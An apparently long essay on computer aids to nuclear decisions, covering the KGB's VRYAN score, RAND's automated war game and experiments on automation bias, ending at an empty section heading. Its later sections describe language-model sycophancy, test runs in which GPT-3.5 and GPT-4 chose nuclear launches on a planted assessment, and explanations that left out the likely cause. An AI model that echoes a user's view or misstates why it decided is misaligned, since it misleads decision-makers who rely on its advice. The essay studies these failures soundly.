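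The search did have some logic, however. Jones argues that the full catalogue, which eventually had 292 warning signs, looks more rational than the shorter list known earlier. For example, the KGB had identified the aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war. Watching for preparations is also a more direct test of intentions than comparing national power. Some officials involved saw the risk of error. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, raised the problem of being deceived by the signs, and Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether a crisis was real.

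It is less certain that these reports changed the VRYAN score. The Board wrote that even innocuous items entered the database, but gave no example of one that changed the score. Fischer found no indication in the Stasi records that the two services had given the warning signs numerical weights. The reports may have added to the leaders' fears directly rather than through the score.

### The war scare of 1983

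The dispute over how frightened the Soviet leaders were centres on Able Archer 83. In this exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. NATO held the exercise every year, but in 1983 it tried out new communication procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert.

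The Soviet reaction was unusual. According to the Board, Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years. Air units stopped almost all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board had "little doubt" that the worry was genuine but found its depth hard to gauge, since American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. It criticised the US intelligence agencies for dismissing the scare in 1984 as propaganda, and urged them to set out rival explanations along with the risks of rejecting each one. In a CIA study, Fischer (1997) also judged it closer to the truth to see Soviet fears as genuine than as disinformation.

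The historian Simon Miles disagrees with much of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He uses records from former Soviet allies to argue that Operation RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Officials were debating which signs to include and did not settle the list until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made.

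Miles also finds little alarm about Able Archer itself. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence treated it as an exercise, and a Stasi spy inside NATO reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes. If Soviet leaders had feared that the exercise would hide a real attack, they would have had the most reason to stay on alert that day. The Board dated the end of the alert about two days later, and this argument is weaker if the Board is right.

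Much of the popular story comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up. The Board's evidence on aircraft and weapons does not depend on his memory. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but considers this normal during a large exercise by the other side.

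Miles's evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and former Soviet officials may not want to admit that they panicked. The Politburo's silence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only a few of its members dealt with security and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was ill and away from the Kremlin. Miles replies that the men who would have advised Andropov, or their close colleagues, mostly denied any such fear, and that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits.

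There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind the United States, but little that they expected an attack that November, and even less that they nearly launched one themselves. Fischer has moved some way toward this view. In his later commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, he wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables had "mesmerized" him and others, although he still thought the fear of war was real.

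### How far the score influenced anyone

The Board and Miles also seem to contradict each other about the computer. The Board describes a working model from 1979, while Miles describes technology that intelligence officials still thought inadequate in 1986. They may be describing different systems. The documents Miles uses mostly concern the catalogue of warning signs and the computers meant to process it. Gordievsky separately reported a large model at the Ministry of Defence that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors. So a scoring model could have been running while the warning system was unfinished, but this is conjecture.

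The Politburo may have received a score every month, but the Board wrote that the extent to which it drove the members' thinking "is not clear". Andropov himself seems to have doubted that the United States would attack. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister who ran the Stasi, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted superiority so they could declare checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

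Soviet officials did not always trust machines either. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, observed that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and he thought his own government should be just as wary of Soviet systems. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

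The premise had more support inside the KGB. According to the Board, officers at headquarters generally agreed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, and many thought events were heading that way. They remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and Soviet calculations suggested that the new American missiles in West Germany could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. VRYAN probably put a number on a fear that these officers already had for other reasons.

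The timing also suggests that the score had limited influence. By 1984 it was at 45, only five points above the critical threshold. If the leaders had been following it closely, their alarm should have grown as it approached 40. But according to the Board, fear of a surprise attack began to fade in the second half of 1984 and had largely gone from the KGB by early 1985. The Board pointed to the fact that no attack had come, the economic cost of competing with the United States, and the departure of some of the most suspicious leaders. It found no recovery in Soviet power that would explain the change.

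The KGB kept looking for warning signs of an attack after the fear of one had faded. It was still compiling monthly reports in 1989 and did not end the project until late 1991. Vadim Bakatin, its last chairman, described the reports as regular assurances that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

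## RAND's automated war game of the 1980s

While the KGB was running VRYAN, the US Defense Department was paying RAND to build a computer war game that could simulate a superpower conflict from the first crisis to nuclear war without human players. The game, which RAND later called the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS), was an early use of artificial intelligence in nuclear strategy analysis. The KGB had built one premise about American intentions into VRYAN's thresholds, whereas RAND wrote several versions of each side's leadership so that users could change the premise and run the game again.

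### What the Pentagon asked for

*The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) traces the project to discontent among nuclear analysts in the 1970s. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, took the lead, and the Defense Nuclear Agency issued a request for proposals in November 1979. The agency complained that the usual calculation, damage expectancy against a fixed set of targets, had no clear relation to goals such as deterring an attack. Analysts also had no good way to examine a war from the Soviet side, and they rarely studied one from start to finish.

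Manual war games supplied some of what the calculations left out. Teams played the two superpowers while a control team played everyone else and ruled on the results of battles. But the games were slow, each covered a single scenario, and the players seldom recorded their reasons. Nobody could replay a game many times with one decision changed, because human players lose interest after a few rounds. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) proposed machine players whose reasons would be explicit and reproducible, so people could debate them.

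The project's designers also started with a view of what American strategy lacked. Davis and Winnefeld drew on a 1978 article by Fritz Ermarth, who held that Soviet planners prepared to survive and win a nuclear war while Americans relied on the threat of catastrophic damage. Davis and Winnefeld listed missing civil defences and an excessive focus on one massive retaliation among America's problems before their system had analysed either. Users of the software did not have to share this view.

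### How the program played a war

The system had five main parts:

- The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union.
- The Blue Agent did the same for the United States.
- The Scenario Agent, which RAND later renamed the Green Agent, decided whether other countries would lend bases or join the fighting.
- The Force Agent kept track of forces worldwide and calculated the results of combat.
- The Systems Monitor decided whose turn it was and kept the records.

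Users could automate any or all of the players, as Bennett and Davis (1984) explained in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*. A human American team could therefore play against a program representing Moscow.

Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, describe how the program for each national leadership reached a decision:

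1. It assessed the current situation.
2. It revised its assumptions about the opponent, other countries and the way combat worked.
3. It projected what would happen if the current course continued.
4. It decided whether to escalate, hold steady or end the war.
5. It chose objectives, then a war plan from a prepared set.
6. It set limits on the plan, such as how much authority commanders had to use nuclear weapons.
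7. It could test the plan in a "look-ahead", a game within the game, and reconsider if the plan failed.

In a look-ahead, the Soviet program played against its own simplified model of the United States. The designers wanted this model to be fallible because real leaders misjudge each other. They did not let the model run look-aheads of its own, since that could have created an endless chain of simulations within simulations.

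Experts wrote the programs' plans in advance because devising a sensible one from nothing was far beyond the AI of the time. Comparisons therefore covered only strategies that an expert had thought to include.

### One escalation decision

One of the American leaderships, "Sam 5", represented a president who would use nuclear weapons in small numbers to show resolve and restore deterrence. Davis and colleagues printed part of a simplified decision table for this president in a conventional war in Europe. In plain words, three of its lines read:

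| Main theatre | Elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Good | Any | Any | End the war |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Continue conventional war |
| No progress | Bad | Bad | Any | Make a demonstrative nuclear strike |

Suppose Soviet forces have pushed into West Germany. The Force Agent reports the position of the front and the losses on each side. Lower-level rules use these figures to assess the ground war, combine that assessment with other information, and rate the main theatre as "no progress". Other rules rate both the situation elsewhere and the prospects as "bad". The third line applies, so the program selects a demonstrative nuclear strike and searches for a plan to carry it out.

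Under Sam 5's strategy, the United States would first strike the territory of one of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies. If Soviet forces stopped, the United States would negotiate a return to the pre-war position. If they kept going, it would launch a second, larger strike that included targets in the Soviet Union. According to a note under the strategy's diagram, Sam 5 "does not really have a best estimate of outcome".

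The third line of the table doesn't account for risk. But in a separate diagram of Sam 5's guiding principles, a president whose war is going badly must ask whether the risks of escalation are acceptable and, if they aren't, should salvage what he can. The designers may have dealt with this in a line they left out of the printed table. Even a reader who can't program can spot the apparent conflict, and an analyst could add a line for high risk and rerun the game.

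### Why there were several Ivans and Sams

RAND called the Soviet leaderships "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams". To create one, an analyst first wrote a short essay on its outlook and aims, then a checklist of its temperament, including its willingness to take risks, attitude to nuclear weapons and opinion of the opponent. The analyst then sketched how this leadership expected a war to unfold and which escalations it would consider, before writing the detailed rules.

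Davis and Winnefeld describe a case where the United States puts its forces on alert worldwide. They designed Ivan 1 to be adventurous and contemptuous of the United States, so he might take the alert as a sign of timidity and press on. The more cautious Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change his plans. If the United States also moved forces towards the confrontation, even Ivan 1 would take notice. An official's claim that an alert alone would deter Moscow might therefore hold for Ivan 2 but not for Ivan 1. Running both was a form of sensitivity analysis that let a user see that the claim depended on an assumption about Soviet temperament.

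The specialists who reviewed the 1986 report disagreed about how realistic "Ivan K" was. This modeled Soviet leader was somewhat aggressive but strongly averse to nuclear war, and tended to proceed by small steps. One reviewer called him "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the United States would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues took the dispute as a reason to keep several models, writing that "there are no experts in this domain, only specialists with varied opinions".

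Some premises were the same in every version. Most of the early work assumed that war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, although the designers noted that Soviet authors began comparable scenarios with American aggression. Every Sam also modeled the United States as a status-quo power with no wish to expand. An Ivan could wrongly assume otherwise, so the system, as RAND had written the Sams, could represent Soviet fear of an American attack only as a mistake. The designers stated both premises openly and said that in principle a Sam need not model a status-quo power, but comparing all the existing Ivans and Sams would not have tested either premise.

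### Who could challenge the rules

Davis and colleagues did not want a "black box" making decisions about nuclear escalation, so RAND developed a programming language, Rand-Abel, that looked fairly close to English. One of Ivan K's rules applies when the Soviet Union is fighting in Southwest Asia and the United States has not yet joined in. If the American rapid deployment force is moving, the program treats the movement as warning of a conventional war with the United States there. The system also logged the reasons for its decisions.

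Even so, the designers said that only people who knew the jargon could read such a rule. Each prototype leadership program ran to about 4,000 lines, and they acknowledged that the combined effect of many rules could be as hard to understand as ordinary code. Channell, in *Problems in Modeling Navies*, thanked RAND's staff for their "guidance, instruction and forbearance" in teaching him the system's "intricacies". Acknowledgements are often politely exaggerated, but an outsider seems to have needed help. The reviewer who objected to Ivan K was responding to the prose essay, which was about a page long, so the essays may have done more than the code to open the premises to challenge.

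Critics could dispute a rule but not prove it wrong, and Davis and colleagues accepted that nobody could validate the models' predictions, even in principle. They proposed judging the models by whether they usually did as well as human control teams, used the variables that experienced officials thought important, and helped analysts think more clearly. A model could meet all three standards, which are sensible for an aid to discussion, and still be a poor guide to what Soviet leaders would do.

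### Too many wars to run

In 1983 Davis and Winnefeld reported only illustrative results, from a handful of simulated wars that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. By 1986 RAND had shown the leadership models to many people in briefings and demonstrations, but nobody had yet examined them thoroughly. RAND was still developing the system in 1990, when Davis and Howe described its treatment of strategy and command in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*. These reports describe work in progress, so they are weak evidence on whether the system helped or misled decision-makers.

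The number of games needed to test different assumptions was a practical problem. Davis and Winnefeld imagined a Pentagon study that varied which Ivan and Sam were used, the behaviour of other countries, American forces, battle results and luck. Playing every combination would take 5,760 games with only a few values for each variable, and about 410 million with the number of values they would have preferred. They expected to play two to four full games a day, so even the smaller study would take at least 1,440 days without shortcuts. They hoped to cut the number of games by a factor of three by reusing parts of earlier ones, and by a further factor of three to ten by sampling.

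A quicker way to save time was to use only a best estimate of how other countries would behave and how battles would turn out, which would leave just 18 games. But it would also leave a single Ivan, so the study would again rest on one assumption about Soviet leaders. An analyst in a hurry could easily give up the comparison between Ivans that made the system valuable.

Davis and Winnefeld proposed summarising the games in bar charts that showed how often each outcome occurred. The results in such a chart depend on which leaderships the analyst includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that war breaks out in 80% of the games with Ivan 1 and 20% of those with Ivan 2. If both play the same number of games, the chart shows war in 50%. Including as many games with a third Ivan, as bold as the first, raises the figure to 60% without any new evidence about the Soviet Union. Davis and Winnefeld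 warned that misuse of these charts could be "quite dangerous" but thought them essential because a written account of so many games would be incomprehensible.

They also acknowledged that analysis could be used to justify views already held. Officials might see only a few cases that matched their biases, and an advocate could choose from thousands of games. They listed improper uses of the system, including proving one strategy superior to another and "snowing" senior officials, which they said had happened with systems analysis in the early 1960s. They wanted users to follow professional ethics and to be selected by high standards, but the software could not enforce either.

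### The "base of sand"

Paul Davis, who directed the RAND project, later co-wrote one of the strongest criticisms of American combat models. He and Blumenthal argued that many of these models stood on a "base of sand". The Defense Department was eager to link models together and use them more widely, but took far too little interest in whether their content was valid. People seldom verified the models well and were confused about what they assumed. No national office was responsible for fixing these problems.

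Davis and Blumenthal wanted the theories behind the models tested through historical research, experiments and systematic interviews with experienced officers. They proposed an Office of Military Science to encourage this work and to sponsor comparisons between rival models. They did not want the office to certify models centrally, partly because a model's suitability depends on the study that uses it.

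Their paper covered conventional forces and named the RSAS only as an example of a war-gaming model, so it was not an assessment of RAND's nuclear work. But the system's nuclear decisions depended on the results of conventional battles. Sam 5 turned to nuclear weapons after the ground war had stalled. If the Force Agent made the Soviet army advance too quickly, the program could order a nuclear strike by mistake even if every rule about escalation was sensible. In 1983 Davis and Winnefeld called existing force models relatively poor for their purposes. Where they had no adequate simulation, they used "scripted models", which prescribed results based on history, expert judgment or human war games. Scripted models are a reasonable stopgap when users know about them, but people debating Ivan's temperament might not think to question how fast the model moved Soviet tanks.

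According to Hanley's *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017), Pentagon officials nevertheless came to regard computer simulations as more objective than war games. Hanley, a former naval officer with long experience of war gaming, points out that such simulations still contain human decisions, "embedded in the simulation construction and the choice of inputs". RAND's designers made the decisions of national leaders visible, but many of the judgments about combat remained in the underlying calculations.

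### Readable rules and learned models

In RAND's system, the assumption that a stalled war justifies a nuclear strike was one line of a table. A critic could ask who wrote that line and change it without changing the others. A large language model that plays the American president may also tend to treat a stalled war as grounds for a nuclear strike, but no single line contains that tendency, and nobody can print a complete list of the model's assumptions about war.

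RAND's log came from the rules the program had applied. A language model can explain its choice in fluent English, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. A user could give a language model RAND's essay on Ivan K as an instruction, which anyone could read. But no one could look up how the model interprets "somewhat aggressive", and two models might act on the same essay differently.

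Learned models can handle a wider range of situations than RAND's programs could. RAND's analysts would have needed a different framework for a war that began with both superpowers intervening in the Middle East, and their programs could choose only from plans that someone had already written. A language model can respond to an unfamiliar crisis and suggest its own plan. Its advice may be as well founded as Sam 5's, since RAND's rules were also guesses about a kind of war that had never happened. But Sam 5's critics could find the guess they disagreed with and rerun the war game without it.

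## Experiments on deference between people and machines

A leader whose staff cannot trace a language model's assumptions still has to decide how much weight to give its answer. Relying too heavily on a machine is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as ordering a strike on a false warning. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as overlooking signs of an attack that the warning system did not detect.

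Researchers call the opposite fault algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that it is reliable. Either fault can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification failed and three people died, partly because standard practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

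Deferring to advice is a mistake only if the advice does not warrant it. An official who is right 60% of the time should usually follow a tool that is right 90% of the time. An experiment therefore has to record both whether the advice was right and whether people took it.

### The nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022 and published the final version of their study in 2024. They recruited 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

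Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, with the last five harder. In the test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the researchers partly or wholly hid some of the features. After answering, they usually got a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer.

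The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. This made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in testing. The main finding concerned people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice, with other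 characteristics held at their average.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little background trust it too much, and people with a lot know when to check it. The participants who relied most on the AI had around an average level of background. The results for the most knowledgeable participants are less certain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

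The curve measures reliance, not automation bias, because it counts a changed answer equally whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, and guessing would have given 2.5. The people who did worst during practice provide better evidence for the theory. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

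### Cadets and targeting personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The adjustment for practice scores matters because cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public.

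Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become common. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

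The study's figures for algorithm aversion, which show cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, probably overstate distrust. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, about 519 (2,360 × ½ × 0.44). The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the same correct answer as the AI and had nothing to change.

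A larger military study did find distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system the military uses for targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study, and people who know researchers are watching may take more care than they would on an ordinary shift.

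People may also ignore a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre found that participants in realistic battlefield simulations did not always consider the AI tool's data, although most researchers assume that users will at least do that.

### Closer to strategic advice

The experiment closest to a nuclear decision comes from an undergraduate thesis, Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written the assessments to suit the experiment.

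After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

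These percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. With groups that small, the true difference between the reliable AI and no AI could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 41 points, although the observed difference was 23. Participants could see every indicator the AI had supposedly used, so it had no secret information to justify their deference. But Tao did not test the same advice from a human expert, which might have been just as persuasive. Also, 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

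Discussions among experts suggest more caution about AI advice. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a Carnegie Endowment workshop about an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked and why it would recommend a given action, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow a decision.

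The exercise involved no leaders and no working assistant, and it did not measure delay, although some later accounts describe it as a war game in which leaders delayed their decisions. The participants also saw the opposite danger. One compared an AI at a national security meeting to Henry Kissinger being there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that under time pressure even experienced experts might hesitate to contradict the AI.

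A workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, suggests that people's trust in an AI depends on whether its answer matches what they expect. In the workshop, described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technologists worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times under different conditions. When the AI's output matched what a group expected, the group tended to treat it as confirmation. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." When the output contradicted the group, people were more likely to set it aside than to explore it. The report is qualitative, and much of it records what participants thought real leaders would do, so it cannot show how often this happens.

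Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI systems used in a fictional war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also preferred some human control and international regulation. The officers were responding to descriptions of systems, so their answers may not predict how they would act on an actual recommendation.

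### When the machine defers to the leader

Language models can also defer to people by agreeing with a user's stated or implied view, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to be agreed with, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

A tester can measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question in three versions, in which the user supports a strike, opposes it, or gives no opinion. If the model recommends the strike in 70% of answers to a supporter and 30% of answers to an opponent, the user's view has changed the rate by 40 percentage points.

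Tao also gave the five crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI's assessments, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now old, ten runs is a small number, and the opinion came from a supposed decision-support system rather than from the user. Still, the result shows that an opinion in a model's instructions can outweigh the evidence given with it.

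An invented exchange shows how a leader's preference could come back as independent advice:

1. A president tells staff that a small nuclear strike on an airbase would probably end a war.
2. An aide asks a language model to assess "the President's view that a limited strike would end the fighting".
3. The model generates a supportive assessment, with reasons why the enemy would back down and a 20% risk of escalation.
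4. The aide copies the reasons and the 20% into a briefing paper but leaves out the question.
5. The President reads that "AI analysis" supports the strike, and counts this as a second opinion.

Nobody in this story lied. The aide could have caught the problem by asking again without mentioning the President, and then once more saying the President was opposed. If the estimated risk came back as 35% and then 50%, the President's opinion had considerably influenced the original figure.

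Probability theory shows how much such agreement is worth. Suppose the President is 60% sure of being right. An independent adviser would agree 80% of the time if the President is right and 30% of the time if not. A sycophantic model would agree 95% and 85% of the time. After each one agrees, the President's confidence should be:

- independent adviser: (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%;
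- sycophantic model: (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 63%.

The sycophantic model's agreement should raise the President's confidence by only three percentage points, but a president who mistakes it for an independent opinion will become twenty points more confident. The model's disagreement should lower the President's confidence to 33%, which is nearly as far as an independent adviser's disagreement should lower it (30%). So a leader should take a sycophantic model most seriously when it disagrees, but the groups in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop tended to set disagreement aside.

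### Remedies for the individual user

In the Israeli experiments, approval rates for strikes differed depending on whether the information came from a human or an AI, but more detailed information removed the difference. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Equal approval rates do not show that people caught more bad advice, however, because they could be wrong equally often about both kinds of strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias research to support designs that make users check the output themselves. They warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

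A language model's explanation can also omit what probably caused its decision. In five of the nine runs in which GPT-3.5 launched, its explanation called the warning data high-risk and did not give the AI assessment as a reason. The model had never launched on the same data alone, so the assessment had probably made the difference. An official who read one of those explanations would have checked the warning data instead of the assessment.

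**Displayed confidence.** Describing the AI as extensively tested made people in the nine-country experiment only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. Cadets reacted more strongly, changing 8.5% of their answers when an adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in real life, where testing is usually evidence of quality, but in the experiment the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the label didn't indicate whether the advice was right.

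An official could make a weak recommendation more persuasive by giving it a good label or a precise-looking probability. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noticed that clear graphs and confidence intervals made outputs seem credible even when nobody could see the reasoning behind them. They worried that leaders would mistake likelihood estimates for objective truth.

Tao's training result is the most encouraging, since seeing one failure cut launches from 31.4% to 9.1%, about the same as with no AI. But the training failure and the test were both false alarms, and Tao did not check whether the same people would also have ignored a correct warning. If so, the training replaced automation bias with undue distrust. Training is also harder when the system is reliable. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently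 accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Operators of a good warning system may work for years without seeing it fail, so their instructors would have to simulate failures.

People who write down their own judgment before they see the machine's have something to compare it with. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether this helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. Some still followed wrong advice, so the method does not fully prevent automation bias. A proper test would show half the participants the advice first. It should also count how many rejected good advice, since committing to an answer may make people stubborn.

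This remedy can also make sycophancy worse if the leader shows the written view to the model, because a sycophantic model will echo it. The leader should keep the note, and the aide should put the question to the model without it.

In the last round of their workshop, Pogrebna and Paul added automated warnings about where bias might enter a decision, without recommending any action. Participants discussed whether the warnings had helped, but the exercise produced no effect size to compare with Tao's.

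### The distance from a real nuclear decision

| Study | Participants | Decision | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | The right answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | The same | The right answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike? | Approvals with human information |
| Tao | 113 people, mostly non-experts | Launch nuclear weapons first? | Launches without AI advice |
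| Chivvis and Kavanagh | Technology and regional experts | How to respond to a blockade | No comparison |

The aircraft task is a fair model of one small part of nuclear command, in which a junior officer decides within seconds what a sensor has picked up, but a poor model of a president choosing a strategy. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and a participant who gets it wrong loses nothing. A president would have to judge what an adversary will do next, would hear most of the analysis through advisers, and could not take back a launch. Even Tao's participants could learn how good the AI was from four earlier crises with known outcomes.

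Real leaders might defer less or more than Tao's participants did. Tao suggests that they would think harder because of the stakes, and might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, the system might combine thousands of indicators instead of 25, and they might have come to rely on it after years of good experience.

The lack of a right answer also makes automation bias harder to define. Nobody can say that a president followed wrong advice about deterrence if nobody knows what the right advice was. Researchers can still test whether people give the same argument more weight when it comes from a machine rather than a person. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends war games simple enough to play dozens or hundreds of times with and without AI support. Such games could include the relevant people. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*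 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) had participants from government, the military, industry and universities decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Mistaken trust and the convenient answer

An official might quote an AI's output in a meeting because automation bias leads them to believe it is probably right, or because it supports a decision they have already made, in which case they may not care whether it is right. These two kinds of official should react differently to evidence against the tool. Most of Tao's participants stopped following the AI once they had seen it fail, but an official who only wanted support would look for another tool.

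The aircraft experiments could detect only mistaken trust, because participants had no reason to want an aircraft to be hostile. The European workshop is harder to interpret, because the groups that welcomed agreement may have thought it a sign of accuracy, or they may have been glad of the support. Lushenko (2023) pointed out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they do not trust, so using a system does not prove trust in it either.

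Israel used an AI system called Lavender to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said operators sometimes approved a target in as little as 20 seconds, an account that Rautenbach calls largely unverified. Many people saw this as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, making operators more sceptical would have had little effect, because the error rate was a matter of policy.

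To distinguish deference to a machine from selective use of its outputs, an investigator would need the questions the official asked it, as well as the same records needed to identify analysis produced to justify a decision. A user who rejects three outputs and circulates the fourth has not been misled by the machine. Explanations and training help people who want to be right, but when an official wants a convenient answer, someone else has to see the rejected outputs. This is one argument for rival analysts and red teams.

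## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

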